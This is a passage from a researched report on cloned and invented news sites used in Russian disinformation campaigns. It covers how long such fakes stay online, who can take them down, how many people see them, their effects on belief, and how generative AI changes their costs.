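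The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the wider market of more than a dozen tools. Many did well on some material, but none was accurate enough to trust completely. Chatbots are a poor substitute for these tools. NewsGuard found that three leading chatbots failed to recognise videos from OpenAI's generator Sora as AI-generated in 78 to 95 percent of prompts.

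Voice detectors matter most for Matryoshka's videos, but no one appears to have published a test of them on reporters' cloned voices. Such a test would need to include background music and platform compression, since both can alter a recording.

Even a perfect AI detector could not show whether the named outlet had published an item. The fake Euronews video about the fire in Crans-Montana used a genuine photograph of an explosion in Poland, which an image detector should pass. Reuters Institute's *Spotting the deepfakes in this year of elections* warns that a negative result does not prove an item is real, and recommends combining detectors with image searches and checks of the location. A positive result is also ambiguous, because a real outlet may use AI to retouch a picture or voice a translation.

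## How long fakes stay online

Once a fake is detected, someone still has to persuade a company, an arbitrator or a court to take the site offline. Nobody appears to have published removal times for a large sample of cloned news sites, so nearly all the figures in this section concern phishing.

Time online varies widely among the few fakes with known dates. The site that accused President Macron of links to Jeffrey Epstein was offline by the end of the day, but washingtonpost.com.co was 339 days old when an arbitrator ordered its transfer.

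### Detection delay and removal delay

If someone registers a lookalike domain on 1 March, a blocklist first includes it on 20 March, and the page stops working on 25 March, then the detection delay is 19 days and the removal delay is five days.

In both cases, a few very slow cases pull the mean far above the median. If investigators find five fakes after 1, 3, 5, 10 and 481 days, the median is five days and the mean is 100. The median better shows how long a typical fake goes unnoticed, but the mean is better for estimating the total time that fakes spend online, because it includes the slow case that accounts for 481 of the 500 days.

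For *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing* (2007), Moore and Clayton checked phishing sites twice an hour over eight weeks. Ordinary phishing sites stayed up for a mean of 61.69 hours after somebody reported them, but the median was 19.52 hours. The longest lasted over 17 weeks.

These times fit a lognormal distribution, which means their logarithms follow a bell curve. If the logarithms have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the median time is e^μ and the mean time is e^(μ + σ²/2). Moore and Clayton estimated μ at 3.011 and σ at 1.467, which gives a median of about 20 hours and a mean of about 60 hours, close to what they observed.

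One explanation for the lognormal distribution of removal times is that each removal depends on several separate conditions. Somebody has to notice the site, the hosting company has to be used to handling such requests, and the bank may need contacts with the police in another country. The distribution is lognormal if each obstacle multiplies the delay instead of adding a fixed number of hours.

A fake that nobody detects has no detection date, so it drops out of the data. If the example had five more fakes that nobody ever found, the published median would still be five days, but the median for all ten would be at least 481 days. Clones of obscure papers and clones that use cloaking are probably the most likely to be missing.

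Studies can also overestimate removal times. Moore and Clayton left out sites that were already dead when they first checked, because they couldn't tell whether these had ever been phishing sites. That excluded many of the fastest removals, so their averages are probably too long.

### From registration to removal

*Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (Lim, Mok and colleagues, 2025) covers 690,502 phishing domains collected from seven blocklists between July 2021 and October 2024. Most came from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an association of banks, internet providers and security companies. The researchers found a registration date for 76.3 percent of them.

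They separated domains that attackers had registered from compromised domains, which are legitimate sites that hackers have taken over. They counted a domain as maliciously registered if it contained a brand name or an imitation of one, looked random, or belonged to a batch of similar names bought together. About 66 percent of the domains met at least one test, and they classed the rest as compromised.

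Maliciously registered domains first appeared on a blocklist a median of 16.3 days and a mean of 206.4 days after registration. For compromised domains, the median was 86 days and the mean was 332.1 days.

News clones resemble the maliciously registered domains. The figures for compromised domains are harder to interpret, because they count from the date the legitimate owner registered the domain, possibly years before the hack. Half of these domains were also less than three months old when a blocklist added them, which is young for an established website. Some probably belonged to attackers but met none of the tests for malicious registration.

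The delay also depended heavily on which organisation the phishers imitated. The median was 1.4 days for the US Postal Service, 52.5 days for Facebook and 440.4 days for Microsoft. Lim and colleagues suggest that some organisations monitor more actively or attract cruder fakes. The median of 16.3 days for maliciously registered domains is therefore a poor prediction of the delay for fakes of Le Point or the Yorkshire Post.

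A listing also protects only people whose browser or mail filter uses that list. Four of the other six lists added domains a median of two to four days after APWG did, but one, Phishunt, took a median of 930.8 days.

Lim and colleagues report that domains disappeared an average of 11.5 days after detection. Squatted domains, the group most like news clones, lasted an average of 23 days. The paper gives no medians, so the typical domain may have disappeared sooner.

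The study took a domain's last appearance in the zone files, the registries' lists of active domains under each ending, as the date of its deregistration. That date can differ from the date the fake page was removed, because a hosting company can delete an article and leave the domain active for months. A domain also leaves the zone file when its registrar suspends it, even though the customer still has it registered. If police seize a domain and point it at their own server, it stays in the zone file and looks as if nobody had removed it.

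Detection took longer in more recent data. The attack domains in Mashood and Nabeel's 2026 collection were a median of 60 days old when VirusTotal first recorded them. About 7 percent were at most a day old and 30 percent at most a week. One in ten was more than 403 days old. Lepoint.fyi would have been older still, because Doppelganger's operators held it for 17 months before using it.

That doesn't mean detection has become slower since 2024, because the 2026 collection covers malware and other threats as well as phishing, and the age figures leave out domains that were at least three years old. VirusTotal's first record of a domain can also come before any scanner flags it, so the true detection delay could be longer than 60 days.

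### How long the pages last

In *7 Days Later*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured how long pages, rather than domains, stayed online. For five months, their program visited 286,237 phishing addresses from APWG's list every 30 minutes and counted a page as gone after three failed visits in a row. After listing, the pages stayed online for a mean of 54 hours and a median of 5.46 hours.

| Study | Time measured | Median | Mean |
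|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and Clayton | from report until the page is gone | 19.5 hours | 61.7 hours |
| Lee and colleagues | from listing until the page is gone | 5.5 hours | 54 hours |
| Lim and colleagues | from registration to listing | 16.3 days | 206.4 days |
| Lim and colleagues | from listing until the domain is gone | not given | 11.5 days |
| Mashood and Nabeel | from registration to first record | 60 days | not given |

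On average, the domains that Lim and colleagues studied stayed online after detection about five times as long as these pages did. The ratio is rough because the samples differ, but the gap is large enough that quoting 11.5 days as the lifetime of a phishing page would be misleading.

Researchers often cannot tell why a page disappeared. For the ten most imitated brands, Lee and colleagues found that 67 percent of the sites went offline because the domain no longer resolved and 27 percent because the server no longer had the page. Either error could mean that a company removed the site or that the criminals abandoned it. About 3 percent of all the addresses came back online after the program had counted them as gone.

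Blocklists often added sites too late to help. Google Safe Browsing listed only 18 percent of the addresses, and 84 percent of those were already offline when they were listed.

Lee and colleagues also found that sites which changed their appearance more than 100 times lasted a median of 17 days, compared with less than two hours for sites that changed once. They conclude that changing the design helps a site evade detection. But the program checked sites only every half hour, so a site had to survive for about 50 hours before it could show 100 changes. Some or all of the difference could arise because long-lived sites had more time to change.

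Phishing sites may be a poor guide to how long news fakes stay online, because banks pay companies to remove phishing sites. A later study by Moore and Clayton, reported by CircleID (2008), found that phishing sites lasted about five days longer when the bank's take-down company didn't know about them.

The 2007 study provides the closest evidence on deceptive sites that no bank urgently wants removed. One criminal network hosted both fake bank pages and websites that recruited "mules", people who pass on stolen money. The phishing domains stayed online for a mean of 196 hours, and the 15 recruitment domains for 463. Moore and Clayton inferred that removing the recruitment sites was not a priority. Invented news outlets have the same advantage, since no real newspaper exists to complain about them.

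### Who can remove a fake

Several bodies can act against a fake site, each on different grounds.

| Route | Who decides | Ground | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting company | the company | its terms of service or local law | from immediate to never |
| Registrar | the company | its contract with ICANN, its terms or local law | two to three business days in ICANN's examples |
| Registry | the organisation that runs the ending | much the same | often waits for the registrar |
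| Trademark arbitration | an independent panel | confusing name, no legitimate interest, bad faith | 52 days for washingtonpost.com.co |
| Court seizure | a judge | evidence that the domain served a crime | about 16 months for forward.pw, counted from the lease of its server |
| Sanctions | a government | foreign policy and security law | no direct effect on the site |

The hosting company can delete a single page without affecting the rest of the site, so complaining to the host is the best option when hackers have hidden a fake on a legitimate site. This works badly against an operator who chooses the host carefully. Qurium (2024) found that Doppelganger relied on newly created networks around the company Aeza International. These networks accepted cryptocurrency and advertised "bulletproof" hosting, a term for services that ignore complaints.

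A registrar can suspend the domain, whichever server it points to. But it cannot suspend a single page or subdomain, so everything else under the same domain goes offline too. That would matter little for CopyCop's expressactus.fr, but suspending a blogging service's domain would take thousands of users' blogs offline. A registry can also suspend any domain under its ending, though it may leave the decision to the registrar.

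Only the trademark owner can bring an arbitration case, so arbitration doesn't help against an invented outlet. The site can normally stay online while the panel decides. A newspaper that wins gets the domain, and no one else can register that exact domain as long as the paper keeps renewing it.

Sanctions apply to people and companies rather than domains. The US Treasury sanctioned ten people and two organisations on the day the US announced its seizure of the Doppelganger domains, according to The Daily Muck's *Feds Seize Domains Allegedly Owned by Russian Malign Influencers*. American companies may not do business with people on the sanctions list, but a registrar can refuse such a customer only if it knows who the customer is. Ilya Gambashidze, whose agency runs Doppelganger, was sanctioned, but new clones attributed to the campaign still appeared in October 2026.

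### Whether the 2024 rules on DNS abuse cover a fake article

ICANN, which coordinates the global domain name system, has contracts with registrars and with the registries of generic endings such as .com and .fyi. Since 5 April 2024, these contracts have required a registrar with actionable evidence of "DNS abuse" to act promptly to stop or disrupt it. A registry with such evidence must at least pass it to the registrar.

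ICANN's *Advisory* on the rules limits DNS abuse to malware, botnets (networks of infected computers), phishing, pharming and spam that delivers any of these. Pharming sends visitors to a fraudulent site by tampering with domain lookups or redirecting their traffic. Phishing is the only one of these that resembles cloning a newspaper, and its definition mentions "copycat websites". But to count as phishing, an attack must trick the victim into revealing sensitive information, such as a password or account number, or in some campaigns into installing malware.

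A fake article that steals no data and installs nothing is therefore not DNS abuse, even if it copies The Washington Post exactly, and the 2024 rules don't require registrars to take it down. The trade publication Domain Name Wire also notes that the rules don't apply to website content unrelated to the listed abuses. NiceNIC, a registrar, tells the public that ICANN's framework does not regulate all online content.

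An older part of the contract covers other kinds of abuse, including illegal activity. It requires registrars to investigate and respond to reports, but does not specifically require them to suspend the domain. In January 2026 ICANN used this provision against a registrar that had failed to investigate reports about nearly 20,000 domains allegedly tied to investment and cryptocurrency fraud, according to its *Contractual Compliance Update* (2026). A broadcaster could use the same provision against a scam site that carries its logo. A newspaper could also report a propaganda clone as trademark counterfeiting, but the registrar could investigate and still leave the clone online.

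ICANN's contracts don't cover country-code domain endings. Washingtonpost.pm would have been outside the rules even if it had stolen passwords, because .pm belongs to the French territory of Saint Pierre and Miquelon. Doppelganger's three clones of October 2026 had generic endings, which the contracts do cover, so the main obstacle in their case is the definition of abuse.

ICANN's rules set no deadline for registrars to act, even on phishing. In one of ICANN's examples, a registrar suspends a five-day-old domain with a fake bank login within two business days, but ICANN says such times are only illustrations. DNSRF, a research organisation that tracks reports of phishing and malware, found that the share resolved within 24 hours rose from 11 percent in September 2024 to 22 percent in March 2025. It considers average times above 24 hours a breach of the rules, a stricter reading than ICANN's.

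The new contracts may explain part of the increase, but the data begins five months after they took effect, so there is no earlier rate for comparison. SIDN, the registry for the Dutch domain .nl, concludes in *ICANN's anti-abuse measures look to be having the desired effect* that companies now handle reports better, but leaves open whether the measures are working.

ICANN enforces the rules where they apply. Between April 2024 and December 2025 it opened 463 investigations, which led registrars and registries to act against more than 22,000 malicious domains. It also ended the accreditation of the Estonian registrar Trustname.com from 11 September 2026, after four breach notices in one summer, according to CADE's *ICANN terminates two registrars over compliance and DNS abuse failures*. ICANN said the registrar had repeatedly failed to act properly on abuse reports, including phishing reports.

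Cloaking would make complaints harder to act on even if ICANN widened its definition. Registrars can act only on evidence they can check, and ICANN's enforcement staff say that pages that load only under certain conditions make it harder to judge whether a registrar should have acted. Because the front page of washingtonpost.pm was blank, a complaint about it would have needed the full link to an article and a screenshot.

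Two proposals could change the rules. The ICANN Business Constituency's *BC Comment on The Preliminary Issue Report* (2025) calls for a process to update the definition of DNS abuse at least every two years, which would give newspapers a regular chance to argue for including impersonation. webhosting.today's *ICANN meets June 8* (2026) describes a second proposal, which would require a registrar that receives a complaint about one domain to investigate the customer's other domains. That might have exposed all three of the 2026 clones after a complaint about one, if their buyer used a single account. But if the new duty applied only to DNS abuse, a complaint about a fake article would not trigger it.

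### The seizure of September 2024

On 4 September 2024 the US Justice Department announced the "ongoing seizure" of 32 Doppelganger domains under money laundering and criminal trademark law, so it did not need ICANN's definition. *When DOJ Comes for Your Domain* (Boyle, Pustilnik and Drell, 2025) explains that prosecutors can seize a domain before they have identified and convicted the person who registered it. They only have to persuade a judge that the evidence justifies a warrant.

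The court ordered eight registrars and registries to point the domains at the FBI's name servers, the machines that answer lookups for a domain. Domain Incite, a domain industry news site, reports that Identity Digital had to redirect 11 domains, Verisign and Namecheap six each, and GoDaddy three. These four American companies controlled 26 of the 32 domains, and a US court can give them orders wherever their customers live. Another order went to the .pw registry in Palau.

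Visitors to the seized domains saw a seizure notice, a placeholder or, in some cases, what Domain Incite calls counter-propaganda presented as news. The FBI had taken the domains but not the servers, so the operators could serve the same pages from new domains.

DFRLab's *Doppelganger websites persist one month following US government seizures* (2024) identified twelve new sites created within a day of the seizure. They had the same names as seized sites but different endings, including .cc, .co, .pw and .so. The operators registered some of them within minutes or seconds of each other. All four endings are country codes, so ICANN's abuse rules did not cover these domains, although the operators may simply have chosen endings where the names were free.

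DFRLab could count only the sites it found, so twelve is a minimum. The operators may also have abandoned some of the 32 domains instead of replacing them. By November a German registrar had blocked most of the campaign's replacement domains, so at least some of them lasted two months or less.

The government's preparations took far longer than the operators' response. The affidavit ran to 277 pages, according to CBS News' *U.S. accuses Russia of wide-ranging interference campaign in 2024 election*. The lease on forward.pw's server was already about 16 months old at the seizure. But the affidavit made the campaign's planning documents public, which an ordinary registrar suspension would not have done.

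How much a removal reduces the time operators have a working site depends on how soon they lose the clone and how soon they replace it. If a clone stays up for L days and its replacement takes R days to appear, the operators have a working site for L/(L + R) of the time. The table assumes that a replacement takes one day, roughly as in September 2024, and that the operators replace every clone they lose.

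| Time until removal | Share of time with a working clone |
|---|---|
| 5.5 hours | 19% |
| 1 day | 50% |
| 11.5 days | 92% |
| 23 days | 96% |
| 16 months | 99.8% |

Removing the clone within hours would keep it offline most of the time, but removing it after 11.5 days, the average for phishing domains, would hardly interrupt it. Operators with spare clones ready can further shorten the time offline by pointing their redirect server to a new clone. Even a brief interruption could matter while a story is spreading, because readers may not arrive evenly over a fake's lifetime.

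## How many people see the fakes, and what it does to them

Taking a fake offline protects only the people who would have opened it later. Their number depends on when readers arrive and on what counts as a reader. Published audience figures for Doppelganger range from 74,000 clicks to 38 million accounts, largely because they are based on different measures.

| Figure | What it counts | What can inflate it |
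|---|---|---|
| Posts | messages that carry or link to a fake | automated accounts that nobody follows |
| Views | times a platform displayed a post | repeat displays, people scrolling past, bots |
| Reach | accounts that saw a particular advert | adding up the reach of several adverts |
| Clicks | requests for the linked page | bots, researchers, the operators' own tests |
| Readers | people who read the page | pages left open but unread |
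| Changed beliefs | people who think differently because of the fake | people who already agreed with it |

Click counts can also understate exposure, because a post can convey the claim to people who never open the link. For example, the English posts linking to Doppelganger's Hebrew clone of Walla! conveyed the claim themselves.

### When phishing victims arrive

Phishing victims leave traces that newspaper readers don't, such as a fraudulent payment. Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used these traces in *Sunrise to Sunset* to work out the timing of attacks on customers of a large financial company. Many phishing pages load images from the real company's servers or send the victim to its real site at the end. In either case, the company's server can record the visit and the address of the phishing page. If the visitor's browser has a cookie from an earlier session, the company can also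 tell whose account is at risk.

Over a year from October 2018, the researchers recorded visits to 404,628 phishing addresses. On average, the first victim arrived 8 hours and 44 minutes before the security industry detected the attack, and the last arrived 12 hours and 26 minutes after. About 62 percent of victims came before detection. (The paper gives 62.73 percent before and 37.73 percent after, which add up to more than 100, so one figure is probably a misprint.)

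Browser warnings took hours to have their full effect. An hour after detection, attacks were still about 72 percent as effective as before, and after two hours they were 44 percent as effective. From the seventh hour on, effectiveness stayed below 10 percent. A cloned newspaper that isn't on any blocklist would not trigger these warnings.

The averages describe a typical attack, but the largest tenth of attacks accounted for 89 percent of victims. One campaign on a hacked domain lasted 259 days and produced about 560 recorded events a day, while another produced nearly 50,000 in a single day. The researchers looked mainly at the week before and the week after each report of an address, which limits the influence of long-lived attacks on the averages.

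The paper's headline figure of 4.8 million victims is too high. Its table shows that this is the number of recorded events from known customers, after excluding 3.8 million events from automated crawlers. The average victim loaded 2.43 pages, which suggests roughly two million visits, and some people may have visited several phishing sites.

At least 7.42 percent of the known customers later suffered a fraudulent transaction, which gives phishing researchers a measure of harm.

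A newspaper could still use part of the method. The menu on washingtonpost.pm linked to the real Washington Post, so some readers who clicked it would have appeared in the Post's logs as arriving from the clone. The logs wouldn't include anyone who read the fake article and left without clicking through, and browsers don't always pass on the address of the previous page.

Newer studies count victims using the data that criminals collected. In *The Anatomy of Deception*, Chrysanthou, Pantis and Patsakis (2023) used phishers' mistakes to recover what more than 25,000 people had typed into fake appeal forms for Meta accounts. Many victims filled in the same form repeatedly or fell for another email from the same set of campaigns, so counting submissions would overstate the number of victims.

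*An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (2026) examined the channels that ready-made phishing kits use to send stolen data to the kits' owners. The researchers received 8,635 messages from bots on Telegram and identified 370 leaked credit cards and 425 login codes that victims had received by text message. These counts cover only people who submitted information, presumably a minority of those who saw the pages.

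### What a removal prevents

Suppose visits to a fake article decline exponentially from publication, with a time constant of one day. Each day then brings about 37 percent as many visits as the day before. Removing the article after T days prevents a fraction e^(−T) of the visits it would otherwise have received.

A fake news article probably attracts readers for about a day. Bavaria's domestic intelligence office, the BayLfV, obtained data from two Doppelganger servers in July 2024. Its *Interne Details zu russischer Desinformationskampagne „Doppelgänger“* reports that even articles with many clicks seemed to lose their appeal within 24 hours, so the operators had to keep producing new ones.

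The same clone can carry those new articles. The BayLfV lists 317 uses of spiegel.ltd, the clone of Der Spiegel, over 14 months, or about five a week. The last column of the table is therefore based on the assumptions that a clone would carry 100 articles, one a day, each with the same potential audience, and that nobody replaces the clone after its removal.

| Clone removed after | Visits prevented, one article | Visits prevented, 100 articles |
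|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 78% | 99.8% |
| 1 day | 37% | 99.4% |
| 11.5 days | 0.001% | 89% |
| 23 days | practically none | 78% |

Lim and colleagues found that phishing domains were removed after 11.5 days on average. Removing a clone that late does not stop people from reading its first article, but it prevents most of the later visits. Slow removal is therefore useful against a clone that its operators intend to keep.

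Most of that benefit disappears if the operators replace the clone. If they have a new one running a day later, the 89 percent falls to about 1 percent.

The exponential curve is a simplification, because visits in Oest and colleagues' data rose before they fell, and a politician who shares a week-old article can start a second wave of visits. A later peak would make early removal more valuable than the table's estimates.

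DFRLab's *Doppelganger targets Ukrainian and French audiences via Facebook ads* (2024) found 568 adverts for the campaign and reports that the adverts and the pages behind them typically disappeared within a day. By the one-day mark, when Facebook often acted, about 63 percent of the visits in the one-article model would already have happened. Removing an advert also leaves the clone online, so another advert can link to it.

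### Clicks on Doppelganger's links

The Bavarian records are the most direct evidence of how many people followed the campaign's links. One of the two servers handled links on X, and the other handled links on Facebook. Both ran Keitaro, a commercial redirect program that logs each click in a database.

The BayLfV counted 828,842 clicks in the 250 days from 1 November 2023, or about 3,300 a day. Most came from Germany, France, the United States and Ukraine. Earlier clicks are missing because Keitaro deletes old records automatically.

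Over the full 14 months, the operators created 7,983 entries in the program, each directing readers to a particular article. That suggests an average of only about 100 clicks per entry, though the true average is probably somewhat higher because some entries predate the click records.

Some of these clicks led to sites under the campaign's own invented brands or to genuine articles that suited its argument, including pages from Germany's statistics office and the broadcaster NDR. The clones in the BayLfV's selection account for about 2,600 of the entries, a third of the total. The selection leaves out some clones, so their real share could be larger.

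| Clone | Outlet copied | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| obozrevatel.ltd | Obozrevatel (Ukraine) | 383 |
| unian.pm | Unian (Ukraine) | 366 |
| spiegel.ltd | Der Spiegel (Germany) | 317 |
| lepoint.foo | Le Point (France) | 200 |
| news.walla.re | Walla! (Israel) | 197 |
| fox-news.in | Fox News (United States) | 174 |
| washingtonpost.pm | The Washington Post (United States) | 99 |

The total also includes clicks by the operators, who usually tested a link before releasing it. As a result, the first visit often came from a Russian network address. One test per entry would add fewer than 8,000 clicks, about 1 percent of the total.

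Bots could be a larger source of error. The operators used blocklists and filters to keep bots out, and Keitaro classified each click as coming from a person or a bot. The BayLfV doesn't report how many clicks fell into each group, yet it concludes that the campaign reached over three quarters of a million users, which counts every click as a different person.

### Advert reach

*Influence by Design* (Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova, 2025) analysed 480 leaked screenshots that staff at Social Design Agency, the contractor behind Doppelganger, had taken of their Facebook advertising accounts. According to Facebook's figures in the screenshots, the adverts appeared at least 15.2 million times between May and July 2022 and produced at least 74,000 clicks to propaganda sites, or about one click for every 200 displays. One advert aimed at Italy reached 71,677 users and got 222 clicks.

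The researchers then estimated clicks for more than 8,000 adverts that ran in the European Union from August 2023 to October 2024. Facebook's public advert library gives each advert's reach but not its clicks, so they assumed that people clicked as often as in 2022. The main text gives a total of about 192,000 clicks, but the summary gives 123,000.

Both estimates are well below the 828,842 clicks in the Bavarian records, which cover a shorter period. Most of the recorded clicks may therefore have come from X, from countries outside the advert study, or from bots. The two sources are hard to reconcile more precisely because the study covered only France, Germany, Poland and Italy and did not find every advert.

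Reach figures are much larger than click figures. In *No Embargo In Sight*, Bouchaud, Faddoul and Çetin found 3,826 adverts that reached more than 38 million accounts in France and Germany from August 2023. According to a footnote, this total is the sum of each advert's reach, so someone who saw ten of the adverts is counted ten times.

On an average day, the adverts reached about 139,000 accounts in France and 37,000 in Germany. Over 228 days, that adds up to about 40 million, close to the published total. Because this total can count the same person more than once, it could represent a few hundred thousand people who saw the adverts constantly or tens of millions who each saw one. The average advert reached about 10,000 accounts.

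The press repeated the number without the caveat. Euronews (2024) reported that the propaganda had "reached 38 million users", which a reader would naturally take to mean 38 million different people.

Facebook's data on an older Russian campaign shows that the number of times adverts are displayed can be several times the number of people who see them. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that posed as American activists online, bought thousands of adverts between 2015 and 2017. Averages in *Facebook Ad Engagement in the Russian Active Measures Campaign of 2016* (Silva, Giovanini and colleagues, 2020) imply that Facebook displayed them about 39 million times. Facebook estimated that 11.4 million Americans saw at least one, so each of them saw the adverts three or four times on average.

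According to the same paper, the adverts may have reached over 126 million Americans. Adverts that appeared 39 million times can't have reached that many people. The larger figure probably refers to the agency's unpaid posts, which were far more numerous.

People clicked on the agency's older adverts about nine times per 100 displays, compared with about once per 200 for Doppelganger's. The comparison is loose because a click on the agency's adverts did not necessarily take the user to an outside website. But it suggests that copying a newspaper is not an especially effective way to get clicks, at least with Doppelganger's headlines and cartoons.

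Clicks became a poorer measure of the campaign over time. In June 2024, the contractor's staff discussed replacing links to cloned sites with pictures that contained the whole message. People can read such an advert without visiting a website, so a later fall in clicks would not prove that fewer people saw the propaganda.

### View counts on X and Telegram

*Fool Me Once* (Terroille, Lesser and colleagues) found 1,366 Doppelganger posts on X between 4 and 28 June 2024, each from a different account. X's counters showed over 4.66 million views by the end of June, an average of about 3,400 per post. Many other accounts had shared the posts in replies to popular content, so some of the views probably came from people scrolling past.

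The Bavarian servers were recording clicks that month, and at their average rate they would have logged about 83,000 in those 25 days, from Facebook as well as X. Even if all of those clicks came from these posts, fewer than two views in 100 would have led to a click.

Some replies to the posts appeared to come from real people. The researchers reported the activity to X on 15 July, when 623 posts were still online, but by 23 August X had suspended only one of the accounts responsible. Old posts can keep gaining views, although the BayLfV's data suggests that few people would still click on their links.

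The view counts published for Storm-1516 are far higher. NewsGuard reported 55.8 million views for five false stories aimed at France, an average of about 11 million per story. This total does not mean that most of France's roughly 68 million people saw a story, because anyone who saw all five was counted at least five times, and some viewers may have been in other countries.

Because Storm-1516 uses established influencers, its posts may well reach more real people than Doppelganger's single-use accounts. View counts can't show how many more. To compare the campaigns properly, researchers would need X to publish how many separate accounts saw each story, excluding those it later suspended as automated.

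The only audience figure for the forged Euronews videos of January 2026 is the Telegram channel's subscriber count, 34,861. The actual audience could be smaller, because many subscribers may never have opened the videos, or larger, because others could have forwarded them to people outside the channel. The subscribers had also chosen to follow the channel, so the videos may mostly have reached people who already agreed with their message.

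### Search engines and chatbots

Search engines and chatbots can lead people to a fake long after the original posts have stopped circulating. A reader who found a Doppelganger article through Google would go straight to the clone and bypass the redirect server, so the campaign's click records would probably not include that visit.

When a chatbot summarises a fake article in its own words, the user may not even see the fake site's web address. In June 2024, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about false stories from John Mark Dougan's network of invented local newspapers. About a third of the answers repeated the stories as fact, in some cases citing the invented papers as sources.

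In March 2025, NewsGuard ran a similar audit of ten chatbots, using false claims from the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33 percent of 450 answers, and 56 answers linked to the network's articles. NewsGuard worded a third of its prompts as a propagandist might, so ordinary users would probably get fewer false answers.

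Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, found much lower rates when they put a different set of questions to four chatbots. About 5 percent of answers repeated disinformation, and 8 percent referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. The chatbots tended to refer to these sites on narrow topics that reliable outlets had hardly covered.

That finding is especially concerning when the outlet is invented. When CopyCop makes up a story about the nuclear company Orano, no reliable article about it exists until somebody debunks it. A chatbot with web search may then find only the fake and the sites that repeat it.

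Neither audit measures exposure, because researchers wrote the questions and only the chatbot companies know how often users ask similar ones. The results also go out of date quickly, since companies change their models and search systems several times a year.

### Changed beliefs

Researchers have long disagreed about whether anyone can measure the effect of a disinformation campaign. Silva and colleagues describe one group of analysts who thought it impossible to tell whether the Internet Research Agency had affected the 2016 American election. The historian Thomas Rid thought the agency was unlikely to have changed many votes, partly because only 8.4 percent of its activity concerned the election.

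Ladislav Bittman, who worked on disinformation in the Soviet bloc before defecting, said the KGB measured success by the attention a story received abroad and by any political change that helped the Soviet Union. Officers often cared more about how many words the enemy's press printed than whether those words had the desired effect.

Social Design Agency used a similar measure. According to *Influence by Design*, the agency calculated in an internal document what share of posts by one fact-checking organisation in each of four European countries dealt with the agency's material. It concluded that the campaign had succeeded in France and Germany, and recommended expanding in Italy and Spain. By that measure, a debunking counts as a success even if it convinces every reader that the story is false.

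Experiments can measure belief more directly, by showing randomly chosen people different versions of the same item. In experiments with nearly 7,000 Americans, Dias, Pennycook and Rand (2020) found that making a headline's publisher more prominent had little effect on whether people thought the headline was accurate (*Emphasizing Publishers Does Not Effectively Reduce Susceptibility to Misinformation on Social Media*).

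This is probably because the headlines already gave people most of the information they needed. Trusted publishers mostly had plausible headlines, and distrusted ones often had implausible headlines. The publisher's name made a difference mainly when trust in the publisher did not match the plausibility of the headline.

Forgers create this kind of mismatch on purpose by putting a doubtful claim under a trusted name, so the logo may help a fake more than the overall result suggests. It would probably help most when the claim is surprising but not absurd, since readers need little persuading to believe a plausible story and may reject an absurd one whatever logo it carries. This is an inference, though, because the experiments used real headlines with their real publishers.

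Fakes can also leave people unsure what to believe. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of a deepfake in which Barack Obama appeared to insult Donald Trump. About one in six believed that Obama had said the words, and about a third were unsure. Those who were unsure tended to have less trust in news on social media. The video did not carry a forged news brand, so the experiment can't show whether a fake bearing an outlet's logo would also reduce trust in that outlet.

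*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with Süddeutsche Zeitung, one of the German newspapers that Doppelganger cloned. Some of the newspaper's readers took a difficult quiz in which they had to tell AI-generated pictures from real ones. Afterwards, they rated news as less trustworthy, including news from Süddeutsche Zeitung itself.

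Yet they visited the newspaper's website about 2.5 percent more often over the following days, and months later its subscribers were less likely to have cancelled. One explanation is that when people find fakes hard to recognise, they place more value on a source that can check for them. But the participants already read the paper, and the quiz was a warning about fake pictures in general. Someone who learns that a convincing article in Süddeutsche Zeitung's own design was forged could react differently, especially if they don't usually visit the real site.

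## What AI changes in the cost of a fake

Anyone running a fake news outlet has to pay for a site, its contents and an audience. Generative AI has made the contents far cheaper. The site cost little to begin with, and AI has lowered the cost of an audience much less, so the overall saving depends on how the operator finds readers.

### What each part costs

A domain name with most endings costs between a couple of dollars and a few tens of dollars a year, and a basic security certificate is free. CORRECTIV's *Hacks and Propaganda* (2024) lists servers from 5.99 euros a month at Stark Industries Solutions, a hosting company that it links to Russian cyberattacks and propaganda. That price dates from May 2024, but a cloned newspaper needs so little computing power that even tripling the price would hardly matter.

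Copying a newspaper's layout was nearly free long before AI. To display a page, a browser has to download its code, style files and images, and anyone can save those files. Free programs that copy whole websites have existed since the 1990s. Doppelganger's operators were cloning newspaper websites before ChatGPT came out. Operators of an invented outlet have no original to copy, but they can use a ready-made template, as CopyCop's did.

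Writing an article used to take hours, unless the operator stole one. Translating a 600-word article into eight languages would cost $480 at an assumed ten cents a word, compared with a few cents for a language model. But free machine translation already existed, so for operators who would have settled for clumsy text, AI has improved the quality more than it has lowered the price.

Voices and video have also become cheap to fake. In 2025, ElevenLabs sold subscriptions that included voice cloning from about $5 a month. That October, OpenAI charged developers $0.10 a second for its video model Sora 2, so a one-minute clip cost $6, not counting failed attempts. Matryoshka's typical forgeries cost even less to make because they put a logo and a narrator over existing footage.

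| Part | Before generative AI | With generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Domain and server | tens of dollars a year each | the same |
| Page design | almost nothing | almost nothing |
| Articles | hours of labour each, unless stolen | a few cents each |
| Translation | a fee per word, or free and clumsy | a few cents an article |
| Voice and video | a speaker, perhaps actors, and an editor | a few dollars |
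| Accounts | cents to dollars each | the same |
| Adverts | up to about a dollar a click | the same |
| Replacement after removal | a new domain and a copy of the files | the same |

Replacing a seized site costs little because the operator still has the files. At $20 each, replacing all 32 domains that the US government seized in September 2024 would have cost $640. Andrey Sochnikov, an investigative editor at Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, told the investigative news site VSquare that small Russian hosting companies also offer criminals servers very cheaply, and that these customers can abandon them after one or two operations.

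### Accounts and adverts

The best price data on fake accounts comes from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which researchers at the University of Cambridge launched in December 2025. Most platforms text new users a code to check that they have a working phone number. Vendors rent out numbers that can receive these codes, and the index tracks their prices for hundreds of platforms in nearly every country.

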